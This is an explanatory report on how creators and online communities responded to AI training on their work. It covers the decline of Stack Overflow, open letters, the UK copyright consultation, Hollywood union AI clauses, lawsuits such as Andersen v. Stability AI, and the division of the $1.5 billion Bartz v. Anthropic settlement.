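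Two features of this study help to separate substitution (people asking a chatbot instead) from protest, although the researchers did not design it for that purpose. The data stop in May 2023, before the strike and a year before the OpenAI deal, so neither can have caused the 25% drop. Also, three of the four comparison sites belong to the same company's Stack Exchange network. If people had been leaving because they disliked the company, those sites should have lost contributors too, and the comparison would have subtracted much of the loss.

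The differences between programming languages also suggest that people posted less because they could use ChatGPT instead, rather than in protest. Posts about widely used languages such as Python and JavaScript fell most, and those about rarer ones fell less. ChatGPT was trained on far more Python than obscure code, so it was a better replacement for posts about Python. Python programmers had no obvious reason to resent AI training more than others did.

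The researchers could not extend the comparison much beyond May 2023. Chatbots got better at mathematics, and people in Russia and China gained access to good models, so the four sites were no longer a fair comparison. Nobody has an equally good estimate for the years when the number of questions fell from tens of thousands to hundreds. Stack Overflow's weekly posts fell from about 60,000 to 40,000 in the six months after ChatGPT's release, and to 30,000 by May 2024.

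### Moderation and saturation

Users had been complaining for years that Stack Overflow was unwelcoming. 虎嗅网's *Stack Overflow快死了，新提问竟比内测时还少* (2026) blames strict moderation from 2014 onwards, and says voters and moderators closed or marked down nearly half of new users' questions. Others had run out of things to ask. One user quoted in Futurism's *Stack Underflow* rarely needed to post, because problems were either easy, already answered or so obscure that asking would be "fruitless".

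Both explanations fit the slow decline after 2014 better than the sudden one after 2022. But strict moderation may have made the sudden decline worse. A chatbot answers in seconds and never closes a question as a duplicate, so the users Stack Overflow had treated worst had the most to gain by switching. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, found no sign of decline in Reddit's communities for software developers while Stack Overflow's activity fell. They suggest that social ties protected those communities. If they are right, it makes little sense to divide the loss between chatbots and moderation, because each made the other more harmful.

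The questions people still ask have also changed. *Stack Overflow Is Not Dead Yet* (Helic and Santos, 2025) found that they became harder after ChatGPT's release. Knowledge at Wharton describes similar work by Neha Sharma, who found that routine questions seemed to have moved to AI tools while new kinds of problems still needed people. This is what one would expect if most askers left because a chatbot could help them. A boycott would have removed easy and hard questions alike, or perhaps more of the hard ones, since experienced users were the angriest.

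### Why experts left

Resentment is probably more common among the people who answered questions. Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland followed 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months. According to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), the users with the highest reputations withdrew disproportionately, and generative AI seemed to speed up their departure.

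Ching's explanation is that AI makes expertise harder to see. According to a summary of the argument by InfrastructureNews (2026), when anyone can produce an answer that looks expert, people who spent years learning a subject may feel that nobody values or recognises their contributions. Amir (2026) quotes Ching's term for this, "signal compression", in *Research shows experts and contributors leaving online communities amidst silent 'knowledge reset'*.

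Ching's reason resembles the strikers' complaints about chatbot answers, but it is not an objection to AI training. An expert could leave for that reason without knowing or caring what OpenAI had trained on. InfrastructureNews dates the faster withdrawals to 2022, but ChatGPT came out only on November 30 of that year, so earlier departures need another explanation, such as older AI coding tools or the site's long decline.

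del Rio-Chanona and colleagues did not find that experts reduced their activity most. Relative to the comparison sites, posts by people with more than 100 earlier posts fell by about 15%, against about 22% for those with between 1 and 100. First-time posters fell by only 8%. The two studies measure different things, since a high reputation is not the same as a large number of posts and leaving is not the same as posting less, so both could be right.

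Experts may also leave because fewer people are asking questions, which gives them less to answer and fewer readers for a good answer. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that experienced users cut back on answers more than on questions, and suggested that answering had become less rewarding because fewer developers were using the site. If so, experts are leaving because the people who asked questions are switching to AI tools, and their departures look like a protest in the data even if nobody is protesting.

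### Asking people and comparing groups

Posting records don't show why somebody stopped posting. For *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities*, Pang, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 217 responses to an online survey in English and Chinese and interviewed 11 people. Participants increasingly used AI because it was convenient, but still turned to communities for complicated or ambiguous questions and when they needed an answer they could trust. They expected the communities to keep shrinking.

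The researchers also warn that the business models platforms adopt to survive can hasten their decline by violating the sense of give and take that keeps volunteers working. They suspect that the most active members want the strictest rules on AI, while occasional visitors are more willing to accept risks to the communities. This would help explain why posts in the policy forums were so much angrier than the site's total traffic suggested.

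Pang and colleagues recruited largely on Reddit and Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, and interviewed current users. Somebody who quit Stack Overflow in disgust in 2024 was unlikely to see the survey. People who leave a platform, whether on principle or by drifting away, are hard to reach afterwards, and those who do reply may remember their reasons as nobler than they were.

Researchers could run a better test with public data by matching people who signed the strike letter with non-signers who had similar reputations, subjects and posting habits, then comparing how many answers each group wrote after the strike and after the OpenAI deal. Chatbots were equally available to both groups, so a larger fall among the signers would suggest protest. A sudden drop in answers but not questions in the week of May 6, 2024, would also suggest protest. The match would never be perfect, because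 people who sign letters differ from those who do not. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

On present evidence, protest explains a small part of Stack Overflow's decline, mostly among people who answer questions. Chatbots explain most of the fall after 2022, though the site was already losing people. This makes it harder to use withheld answers as leverage, because a data strike puts pressure on a company only if the company can tell that people are striking. A few thousand angry contributors are hard to notice when nearly everyone else has stopped posting too.

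### "A change in how people access knowledge"

Stack Overflow responded on October 29, 2026 to reports that it was dead. In a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), its senior vice president of community argued that critics were confusing "a change in how people access knowledge" with the disappearance of that knowledge. The executive wrote that the public site was only one part of the company. AI developers also used Stack Overflow's content to train and improve their models, the executive added, so an answer that a programmer got from a coding tool might have begun as a Stack Overflow post.

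The post cited the company's annual survey, in which 64% of respondents said they visited less often for simple questions. Developers also reported asking more advanced questions and using the site to check what AI had told them. More than 30,000 people took part, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). The 64% figure supports the view that people left for convenience. However, a survey run by Stack Overflow probably overrepresents people who still like the site. It would also take many advanced questions to make up for the lost simple ones, and there were fewer than 1,000 questions of any kind in September.

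Stack Overflow is right that a fall in new questions does not erase the old answers, and that people still benefit from them through AI tools. But many contributors had complained that their answers had become part of products that did not name them, and the company was now presenting this use as evidence of its health. It also did not say where answers about new software would come from. The company had launched a test version of Stack Overflow for Agents, where AI programs share what they have learned and check one another's solutions, which suggests that it does not expect human contributors to return in their old numbers.

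## Open letters, campaigns and union contracts

Writers, musicians and actors could make their demands in public because they had unions, trade associations and famous colleagues. This made them harder to overlook than the programmers who quietly stopped answering questions. They asked AI developers to get their permission and pay them, and also turned to lawmakers and employers, who could make binding rules.

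### Two open letters

In July 2023 the Authors Guild (2023), the largest American organization for published writers, sent an open letter to the heads of OpenAI, Alphabet, Meta, Stability AI, IBM and Microsoft. In it, writers called their books and essays "food" for AI systems, for which "there has been no bill", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Thousands of Authors Demand Compensation for Work That Trains AI* (2023). They wanted developers to get permission before using copyrighted work, to pay for past and continuing use, and to pay when AI output drew on their work, even if the output broke no law.

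The Los Angeles Times' *9,000 authors rebuke AI companies* (2023) reported that more than 9,000 authors had signed by the next day. By late September, the Guild counted more than 15,000 signatures from writers "and their supporters".

The Guild could not force the companies to respond, so it also lobbied Congress. It asked for an exemption from antitrust law, because most authors are self-employed, and self-employed people who set prices together risk breaking price-fixing rules. With an exemption, one organization could negotiate a collective licence for thousands of authors and distribute the fees. The Guild wanted the licence to cover books that developers had already used, but authors would have to opt in to any future use. It also asked for a ban on removing authors' names and other identifying details from their work, according to Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild meets with legislators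 over generative AI concerns*.

The one-sentence Statement on AI Training, published in October 2024, called unlicensed training on creative works "a major, unjust threat to the livelihoods of the people behind" them and said it "must not be permitted". Ed Newton-Rex, a composer who had resigned from Stability AI because the company considered such training fair use, wrote the statement. Hyperallergic's *25K+ Artists Decry "Unlicensed Use of Creative Works" to Train AI* reported more than 25,000 signatures soon after publication, and Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI training harms creators and society, argues AI pioneer* later put the total at nearly 50,000.

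The Authors Guild helped to collect signatures and hoped the statement would influence regulators around the world. The statement was short and did not settle how licences should work or who should get the money, so a novelist, a member of Radiohead and a media company could all sign it. Leaving those questions open probably helped it to gain signatures, but lawmakers who agreed with it would still have had to work out what to do.

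### Britain's opt-out plan

In Britain, campaigners had a specific government proposal to oppose. British law has no general fair use defence, and its exception for data mining covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies pictures in Britain to train a commercial model generally needs a licence. On December 17, 2024, the government proposed a broader exception that would let developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless the rights holder had opted out. It also promised greater transparency about training data.

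The Creative Rights in AI Coalition had launched the day before. It brought together publishers, newspapers, music companies, photographers and authors' societies. They wanted the government to keep and enforce the existing law, and to make developers disclose what they used.

On February 25, 2025, the last day of the consultation, more than 1,000 musicians released a silent album called *Is This What We Want?*, which Newton-Rex had organized. It contained recordings of empty studios and performance spaces, to suggest what the plan would do to music. IPWatchdog's *Respondents to UK AI Consultation Overwhelmingly Want AI Companies to License Copyrighted* (2025) reports that the album's 12 track titles spelled out "The British Government Must Not Legalise Music Theft To Benefit AI Companies."

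The slogan left out the opt-out, which the government considered its main concession to artists. Campaigners expected few artists to be able to use it, and the UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) later conceded that this was a serious uncertainty. If opting out were easy, so many rights holders might do it that developers would still need licences for most valuable work, but if it were hard, developers could use nearly everything for free and small rights holders would lose the most. Several AI developers opposed the plan because they expected so many rights holders to opt out that they would gain too little from it.

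The consultation drew about 11,500 responses. The UK government's *Copyright and artificial intelligence statement of progress* (2025) gives the preferences of the 10,112 people and organizations that replied through its online survey:

| Option | Support |
|---|---|
| Require licences in all cases | 88% |
| Leave the law unchanged | 7% |
| Allow training unless the rights holder opts out | 3% |
| Allow training with no opt-out | 0.5% |

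Campaign groups had written part of this result. More than 3,000 responses used template letters or template survey answers. Suppose that exactly 3,000 of the online replies were templates and that every one supported compulsory licences. Without them, support for that option would have been

$$\frac{0.88\times 10{,}112-3{,}000}{10{,}112-3{,}000}\approx 0.83=83\%$$

so the templates do not explain the majority. But people chose whether to reply, and most of those who did were creators or worked in creative industries. The survey is good evidence that creators disliked the plan and could organize against it, but weak evidence of what the British public thought.

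### Baroness Kidron's amendments

While the consultation was still open, campaigners tried to change the law sooner through the Data (Use and Access) Bill, a government bill that was mostly about other uses of data. Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent member of the House of Lords, proposed amendments that would have required AI developers to follow British copyright law wherever they trained their models, identify their crawlers and disclose what they had copied. The Lords passed the amendments by 145 votes to 126 in January 2025, but the government removed them in the House of Commons.

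In May, Kidron proposed a narrower amendment focused on disclosure. An illustrator who cannot find out whether a company used their work has little chance of suing or negotiating a licence. More than 400 artists and executives, including Paul McCartney, Elton John and Dua Lipa, signed a letter supporting the amendment, and the Lords passed it on May 12 by 272 votes to 125. Ministers argued that Parliament should wait for a full plan on AI and copyright. On May 14 the Commons rejected the amendment, citing its control over public spending, because enforcing a disclosure duty would cost money.

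The Lords voted for new versions of the disclosure duty three more times by June 4, and the Commons kept removing them. Slaughter and May's *UK government opts out of its previously preferred proposal* calls this parliamentary "ping pong". The Lords can delay a bill, but they are unelected and by custom eventually give way. They did so in June, and the bill became law without the duty.

In return, the Act required the government to publish a progress statement within six months, and an economic assessment and a full report within nine. *AI Training and Copyright*, from the law firm BTO, says the compromise essentially kicked "the problem down the road". That is fair with regard to artists who wanted to know whether a developer had used their work, but the delay also kept the opt-out plan from becoming law while opposition to it grew.

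### No preferred option

On March 18, 2026, the UK government dropped the opt-out plan. The technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option", according to Computer Weekly's *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI*. Two months earlier, Squire Patton Boggs' *A year on from UK government consultation on copyright and artificial intelligence* (2026) had credited a well-coordinated campaign by rights holders with shifting the government's position.

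The campaign was probably the main reason the government changed its mind. The government had announced its preference before the protests, and it cited the "strong views" in the consultation when it reversed its position. But the economic case for the plan was also weak. Most large models are trained outside Britain, and the government was unsure that a new exception would bring much of that training there. Many developers wanted a broader exception, so the plan had few committed supporters on either side.

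Britain has kept its existing copyright law for now, the option that 7% of online respondents had chosen. The government promised not to change the law until it was confident that reform would work, and proposed voluntary best practice on disclosure. These decisions protected creators from a weaker law but gave them no new way to find out what developers had used. Companies can also still train models abroad, where British rules on copying do not apply.

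The Freelance's *ʻNo means no'* (2026) reported that the Labour MP John McDonnell told a journalists' union meeting in Parliament in June that campaigners were "not getting very far in terms of firm legislative commitments". Phelan petitioned for a legal duty to disclose training data in *Protect creators' rights*, which passed the 10,000 signatures needed for a government reply. In August the government replied that it was still considering what developers could reasonably provide.

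In a letter dated October 13, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), committee chair Caroline Dinenage asked which minister was now responsible for the subject after a reorganization of departments. She also asked about a consultation on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's face or voice) that the government had originally scheduled for the summer.

### What unions won from employers

A Hollywood studio usually owns the copyright in a script it commissions, so the screenwriter cannot stop it from licensing the script to an AI developer. But screenwriters are employees, so unlike most novelists and illustrators, they can lawfully negotiate and strike together.

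The Writers Guild of America, which represented about 11,500 screenwriters, went on strike for 148 days starting on May 2, 2023. The contract it won restricts how studios use AI but does not ban it. Studios may not treat AI-written text as literary or source material, which protects writers' pay as well as their credit. Without that rule, a studio could generate a rough script and hire a writer to revise it at a lower rate than for an original. Studios also cannot require writers to use AI, and must disclose if any material they give writers was generated by AI. Writers may use AI if the studio agrees.

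The contract does not settle whether training AI on writers' scripts breaks the contract or the law, but it preserves the union's right to argue that it does. In December 2024, after news that AI developers had trained on subtitles from thousands of films and television episodes, the union urged the studios to take legal action. Writers had to ask the studios to defend the scripts because the studios owned them.

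The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, struck from July to November 2023. Its contract requires studios to get an actor's consent before making a digital replica of the actor, and to pay for it. A studio that wants to use a wholly artificial performer in a human role must notify the union and give it a chance to bargain. If the studio creates that performer by prompting a generator with a real actor's name and a recognizable facial feature, it also needs that actor's consent. The contract does not generally forbid training on recorded performances.

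Video-game performers in the same union struck over AI in July 2024 and returned to work the following June. Their agreement, which members approved in July 2025, requires consent and disclosure for digital replicas. Performers can also suspend their consent to new material during a strike, since a company could otherwise keep recording with a replica of a striking actor's voice.

The Animation Guild, whose members do work closer to that of the artists on ArtStation, won less. In the contract its members approved in December 2024, studios agreed to give notice and discuss the effects when they required artists to use generative AI. Artists gained no right to refuse such work or to keep their drawings out of training data. Some members of the union's negotiating committee opposed the deal over its AI terms.

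Unions had the most success bargaining over uses of AI that their members could see. An actor can recognize a copy of their face, and a writer knows whether a producer has handed over an AI-generated script. Training a model on an old script leaves no such sign. Studios with large archives also had little reason to give up training on them, since they might later want to license the archives for that purpose or train models themselves.

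Novelists had no such contract, so in June 2025 a group of them petitioned the large American publishers with similar demands. They asked publishers to promise not to publish books "created by machines" or replace publishing staff with AI. Publishers could ignore a petition more easily than studios could ignore a strike, but this one gained more than 1,100 signatures in less than a day, according to OPB's *Authors petition publishers to curtail their use of AI* (2025).

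Film workers also organized outside their unions. In December 2025 they launched the Creators Coalition on AI, whose founders included the director Daniel Kwan and the actors Natasha Lyonne and Joseph Gordon-Levitt. It called for consent and payment for training data, protection of jobs, safeguards against deepfakes and a continuing place for people in creative work. The founders said they were not rejecting AI altogether. Unlike any single union, the coalition could propose standards for the whole industry, but it could not call a strike to enforce them.

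### Australia and the Netherlands

In October 2025, Australia's government ruled out a copyright exception for data mining, as artists had wanted. Artists were campaigning again in July 2026, when APRA AMCOS, which collects royalties for songwriters, published an open letter with more than 7,000 signatures and took musicians and authors to Parliament House. "Our work is the fuel that powers the AI economy," the signatories wrote, according to AdNews' *Australian creatives petition Parliament to stop big tech's copyright violations* (2026). They added that no AI products could exist without it. This is overstated, since researchers have trained useful language models on openly licensed text alone, but most leading models were built using work like theirs.

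Stanciuc (2026), in *Australia AI copyright fight*, reported that Anthropic and other AI companies were linking billions of dollars of investment in data centres to permission to train on Australian work, and that the governing Labor Party was split. Jenke (2026), in *'Copyright Is Not Up For Negotiation'*, reported that music organizations welcomed a mid-July announcement by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, and that one executive took it as a "clear message" to AI companies to start licensing.

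The relief did not last. In October IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026) described leaked slides in which officials were testing opt-outs. In a joint letter to Albanese, the News/Media Alliance (2026) and other rights holders objected to reported proposals to protect developers from copyright claims if they paid into a fund or signed a set number of licence deals. Such a fund would pay artists something without requiring each developer to negotiate, but the rights holders argued that it would reverse the default by letting developers take work without permission, and would weaken the market for voluntary licences.

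British campaigners also objected. The Creators' Rights Alliance's *Alliance members write joint letter to the Australian Government* (2026) reported that all 23 of the alliance's members had signed a letter against the opt-out. In November APRA started another petition, "Not theirs to take", and The Point's *AI copyright carve-out would be a massive own goal for Australia* (2026) reported that it was also encouraging people to write to their members of parliament. A government that refuses to change the law may later reverse its decision, and AI companies can keep lobbying for longer than musicians can keep visiting parliament.

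On September 29, 2026, the Dutch journalists' union, the authors' association and Lira, which collects payments for writers, protested at Meta's offices in Amsterdam. *Opstand.ai* (van der Ceelen, 2026) lists their demands as transparency, control and fair compensation. The groups wanted a collective agreement because a single translator has little chance of negotiating with Meta. They also accused the company of training on books from illegal online libraries, which they thought meant it could not rely on Europe's data-mining exception.

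### Whom the campaigns represent

Famous signatories attract reporters but have the least to lose. In November 2026 the British actors' union Equity published a letter demanding "personality rights" against AI replicas, whose signatories included Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet. According to Inquisitr's *Ian McKellen and Kate Winslet sign letter seeking AI replica rights* (2026), Equity said more than 5,000 members had signed, while The Guardian put the number at more than two dozen. The lower figure may cover only the well-known names. The working actors easiest to replace with a replica were mostly in the larger group.

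The campaigns also united people with different interests. A publisher and a novelist both want developers to pay, but they may disagree about how to divide the money. Developers can license work more easily from large companies with big archives than from thousands of individuals. In the British consultation, the Independent Publishers' Guild said that 39% of its members had licensed content to AI companies or were discussing it. The Association of Independent Music said that only "very few smaller AI developers" had approached independent record labels. Stack Overflow's contributors were not part of these coalitions, and a rule requiring licences would not have helped them much because their answers were already licensed.

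For some artists, permission matters more than payment. Leah Flanagan of APRA AMCOS told AdNews that recordings by Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander artists can contain cultural knowledge that their communities never allowed anyone to use commercially. A fund that paid for such recordings after a developer had used them would not solve that problem.

Surveys show that artists are more divided than the open letters suggest. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein, 2025) reanalysed answers from 252 practising artists in the United States, nearly half of them painters. Only 60 saw AI art models purely as a threat to art workers, while 44 saw them purely as a positive development and 55 saw them as both. The remaining 93 gave other combinations of answers, such as being neutral on one or both points.

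The artists' views on payment were just as varied. Eighteen people gave the most common combination of answers. They considered AI both threatening and useful, wanted developers to disclose their training data, and thought artists should own the results, but they would have donated their own work. Others wanted a share of the revenue. One proposed a tax on companies that used art from AI trained on an artist's work, and another wrote, "I'm not sure yet."

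Of the artists who had used the models, 29.7% saw them as both a threat and a benefit, compared with 10.9% of those who had not. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein suggest that using the models leads to more nuanced opinions. It is equally possible that artists with mixed feelings were more willing to try them.

These results can be consistent with the survey by Liu and colleagues, in which more than 97% of artists wanted some way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, because an artist can want the power to refuse and still agree to some uses. The samples also differ in that many of Liu's respondents already used Glaze. Together, the surveys support a demand for consent better than a demand that all training stop.

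In a January 2024 survey by Britain's Society of Authors, which drew 787 responses, 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. Yet 22% of all respondents had used it in their own work. The society was campaigning on AI, so members who had lost work may have been more likely to reply.

Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein also asked which of the artists' concerns reached public debate. They collected 125 news articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents from 2013 to 2025, split them into 1,736 passages and used software to sort these into 20 topics by meaning. They then turned the survey answers into 1,259 short statements and checked which topics the statements resembled. Nearly all of them fell into two topics. Many different views about ownership and usefulness ended up in one topic that was mainly about whether AI art is authentic.

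The researchers conclude that public debate amplifies general talk about creativity and loses artists' specific proposals for regulation. That fits the one-sentence Statement on AI Training, which had to leave out such proposals to attract so many signatories. But part of the pattern may come from the method. The survey covered a few fixed subjects, and the statements followed templates, so they were bound to cluster more than free conversation would. The researchers found that the difference in writing style did not explain the result, but that check does not address the survey's limited range of questions.

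The documents also came from the first page of Google search results, and the researchers left out Reddit and Twitter, where artists organized many of their protests. So the study is better evidence of what a policymaker would find in a quick search than of everything artists said in public.

### The case against stronger control

AI developers dispute the campaigners' description of training as theft. In its response to the British consultation, Google described generative models as networks of "learned relationships" rather than databases of stored works. On this view, a model learns facts and patterns, which nobody owns. The argument is strongest for pictures that leave no recognizable trace in a model and weaker for works that a model can reproduce. It also does not answer objections to the copies developers make before training.

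Developers also raised practical objections to some forms of control. Rights holders wanted an opt-out to cover every copy of a work, wherever a developer found it. OpenAI warned that if people could object at any time, developers would need another legal review for each new training run, and would then have to remove works and train again. Respecting objections only when collecting the data would take less work, but an artist who learned about the collection a year later would be too late to object.

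Licences may be harder for small companies to afford than for Google or OpenAI. TechUK, a trade association, said its smaller members already had trouble getting large amounts of data. Requiring every developer to pay could therefore strengthen the companies that artists most resent. Collective licences priced by company size might reduce this problem.

Advocates of open access worry that opt-outs could restrict researchers as well as companies. Knowledge Rights 21, which campaigns for access to knowledge, said that broad opt-outs could force people to get new licences for material they could already read lawfully. A historian who wants software to search thousands of old newspapers might face the same restrictions as a company building a chatbot. Several respondents proposed narrower exceptions for research, which would address much of this concern without letting commercial developers train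 for free.

The Startup Coalition argued that strict British rules would not keep British work out of AI models, because developers would train on it elsewhere and Britain would miss "the economic upside". This is a weakness of purely national rules, and Kidron tried to address it in her first amendments by covering models trained abroad. But developers' ability to train elsewhere also weakens the case for an exception. If companies choose where to train mainly for cheap energy and computing power, or for more permissive laws elsewhere, Britain could give up its creators' rights and still not get the investment.

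Another objection, from people who sympathize with artists, is that more copyright would not help them. The writer Cory Doctorow has compared it to giving bullied schoolchildren more lunch money, because the powerful companies that buy artists' work will take the new rights from them. For example, a publisher could require new authors to sign over AI training rights before it publishes them. Doctorow prefers collective bargaining, and the Hollywood contracts partly support this view. The screenwriters won limits on how studios used AI even though they did not own their scripts, while illustrators who own their pictures have mostly had to negotiate alone.

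## Lawsuits, licence deals and who was paid

Illustrators with no union contract could still sue, which requires neither the developer's cooperation nor a new law. American courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes. But lawsuits are slow. By December 2026, the illustrators' case against the makers of image generators was almost four years old and had no trial date. Authors who sued Anthropic a year and a half after the illustrators filed their case were already receiving money, mostly because the company had downloaded their books from pirate libraries.

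### Is training fair use?

A developer has to copy a picture to train on it. In the United States, copying without permission infringes copyright unless an exception applies, and AI developers rely on the exception for fair use. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the kind of work, how much of the work the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for it. In the AI cases, purpose and market harm have mattered most.

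When courts weigh the purpose of a use, a defendant does better if the use is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work instead of replacing it. In 2015 an appeals court let Google scan millions of books for a search tool that showed readers only short snippets. AI developers similarly argue that they copy a painting of a dragon to extract patterns from it, that nobody looks at the training copy, and that the generator normally draws something new.

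The artists' best reply is that image generators compete with them for work. Google's search tool helped readers find books, but image generators supply pictures to art directors who might otherwise have hired an illustrator. Artists also point out that developers copied whole works for profit and wanted them for their artistic qualities.

Developers often compare training with human learning. An art student may study a thousand paintings and then compete with the painters without owing them anything. Two federal judges in San Francisco disagreed about this comparison in the same week of June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup thought the authors' complaint was no better than objecting to teaching schoolchildren to write well. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria replied that teaching children is nothing like building a product that one person can use to generate countless competing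 works.

The comparison with human learning supports the developers on style, which nobody owns, whether a person or a program learns it. But it does not address the copying. A student can look at a painting in a gallery without making a legally relevant copy, while a program cannot be trained without one. Chhabria's theory that a large volume of new works can count as market harm was also largely untested, because copyright has traditionally protected authors from people who copy their books, not from people who write competing ones.

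Meta won the case brought by 13 authors because they had offered almost no evidence that AI-generated works were flooding the market. Judge Chhabria wrote that his ruling did not make Meta's training lawful in general, and that in many cases training without permission would be illegal. Future plaintiffs therefore knew they had to prove that AI-generated books or pictures were reducing sales of human ones.

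Both judges rejected a simpler argument, that authors had lost the fees developers should have paid for training licences. The argument is circular, because authors are entitled to those fees only if training needs a licence. The US Copyright Office was more favourable to it in a May 2025 report, at least where a market for such licences exists. Judges do not have to follow the Office, but if they do, illustrators who have no licence deal can cite the deals that publishers and platforms sign as evidence of such a market.

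### The illustrators' case

The cartoonist Sarah Andersen and the artists Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt in January 2023 on behalf of all artists in the same position (*Andersen v. Stability AI*). In October 2023 Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the complaint but let them rewrite it. McKernan and Ortiz lost their copyright claims because they had not registered their works with the Copyright Office, which Americans generally have to do before they can sue.

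The artists refiled their complaint with more plaintiffs, more detail and a fourth defendant, Runway, which had helped to develop Stable Diffusion. In August 2024 Orrick allowed their main copyright claims to proceed, deciding only that they were plausible enough to investigate. One claim was that the companies had infringed copyright by distributing Stable Diffusion, because the model contained the artists' work in some form. The artists quoted a boast by Stability AI's chief executive that the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of pictures into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. The boast was useful to the plaintiffs, although it described the model's workings poorly.

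He also allowed a claim against Midjourney under the Lanham Act, a trademark law. Midjourney had published a list of thousands of artists whose styles its generator could imitate, including some of the plaintiffs. They argued that the list falsely implied that they endorsed Midjourney. The claim is unusual because it addresses the imitation of style.

According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), on September 28, 2026, Orrick granted the artists' request for more time over Stability AI's opposition. Opening expert reports are due on December 8. On September 29, 2027, Orrick will hear arguments on whether the case can go ahead for a whole class of artists and whether he can decide any of it without a trial. He wrote that he did not expect to grant more delays.

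Defining the class may be the hardest part of a class action by artists. A judge has to know who is in it, but LAION's catalogue does not record who owns each picture, and most artists have never registered their work. Ownership is much easier to trace for books, which have standard numbers, title pages and publishers.

Other visual artists have sued, with mixed results. Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says* describes a suit by Evox Productions, which photographs cars, against Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt. Evox has 100,000 photos of its own and can afford to sue without a class. A 3D artist in Los Angeles filed a class action against Meta, alleging that it had removed copyright information from art used for training. The judge dismissed the case but let the artist try again, according to Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now*.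 Orrick had rejected a similar claim in *Andersen*.

### Why pirated books cost $1.5 billion

Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued Anthropic in August 2024. The company had bought millions of printed books, cut off the bindings and scanned the pages. It had also downloaded more than seven million book files from pirate libraries, including Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror.

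Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use, as was scanning books that Anthropic had bought, but that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not. IPKat's *The Bartz/Anthropic Settlement is still a hot mess* explains that this left the pirated copies for a trial. Alsup then let the case proceed as a class action, which greatly increased the risk to Anthropic. The final list had 482,460 books. Damages would have come to $362 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per book, and $72 billion at the maximum of $150,000.

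Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion before the trial. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, approved the deal on July 20, 2026. It requires Anthropic to destroy the pirated files, unless it has a legal duty to keep them. According to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026), Anthropic said it had not used these two collections to train any of its commercially released language models.

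The authors gave up their claims over Anthropic's past copying of the listed books, but they can still sue over what its models produce or anything it has done since August 25, 2025. The settlement does not give Anthropic a licence for the future. Frankfurt Kurnit's *What you need to know about the Anthropic AI copyright settlement* points out that the settlement also does not stop Anthropic from training on books it acquires legally.

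The $3,000 per book settled a piracy claim, and it is a poor guide to what permission to train is worth. If Anthropic had bought a used copy of every book on the list for $20 each and scanned it, it would have spent about $9.6 million, less than 1% of the settlement. That would have been lawful under Alsup's ruling, and the authors would have received nothing, because they earn no royalties on second-hand copies. Alsup's ruling does not bind other judges, and no appeals court will review it because the case settled.

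The distinction between bought and pirated copies is little help to illustrators, because most of their pictures were on public web pages, where anyone could download them without using a pirate library. An illustrator who wants to be paid will probably have to show that training itself infringes copyright, which the writers who sued in *Bartz* failed to do.

### What reached the writers

The money available to authors depends on the costs and on how many books people claimed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) quotes the novelist Courtney Milan's calculation, which takes off $101.6 million for lawyers' fees, $2.6 million for their expenses, $18.2 million for administration and $45,000 for the three named authors. The lawyers had asked for $187.5 million. By September the number of claimed books had risen to 449,731, which gives

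$$\frac{\$1{,}500{,}000{,}000-\$122{,}461{,}308}{449{,}731}\approx \$3{,}063$$

for each book, before interest.

The *Status Report* (2026) by Class Counsel in Bartz v. Anthropic puts the first instalment at $2,203.56 per book. Payments began in the week of November 23. Anthropic still owes $450 million plus interest, originally due by September 2027 or 30 days after a large enough fundraising, whichever came first. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Copyright Payout Begins* that the company's stock market listing on November 19 moved the deadline to about December 19. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Bartz Class Counsels says payouts on or before Nov. 15* (2026) estimates that the last instalment will add about $930 per book.

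Many writers receive half of the payment for each book, because the default for most books is an equal split with the publisher. Authors who have regained their rights receive all of it. With an equal split, Bloomsbury could receive about $21 million for its 14,087 titles on the list, while a novelist with one book would get about $1,500. Some publishers have claimed shares of books that went out of print long ago, which delays payment until the dispute is settled.

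Wizards of the Coast owned about 400 *Dungeons & Dragons* books outright and could have kept its share of the Anthropic settlement, about $1.2 million. Entangled Text's *Wizards of the Coast passes its Anthropic settlement share* (2026) reports that the company is instead giving the money to the people who wrote the books. No rule required this, and writers for other companies cannot count on the same treatment.

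The settlement also excluded many books. To qualify, a book needed an ISBN or an Amazon identification number. Its copyright also had to have been registered within five years of publication, and either before Anthropic downloaded it or within three months of publication. The seven million files contained fewer than half a million eligible books, partly because of duplicates and partly because of these rules. One writer complained to Writer Beware's author that a publisher had failed to register three of her books and would now take half the money for the two it did register. In September the Authors Guild (2026) asked publishers to pay authors for such mistakes. Writers whose books aren't listed can still sue, but without timely registration they usually can't claim the fixed statutory damages that made this case so dangerous for Anthropic.

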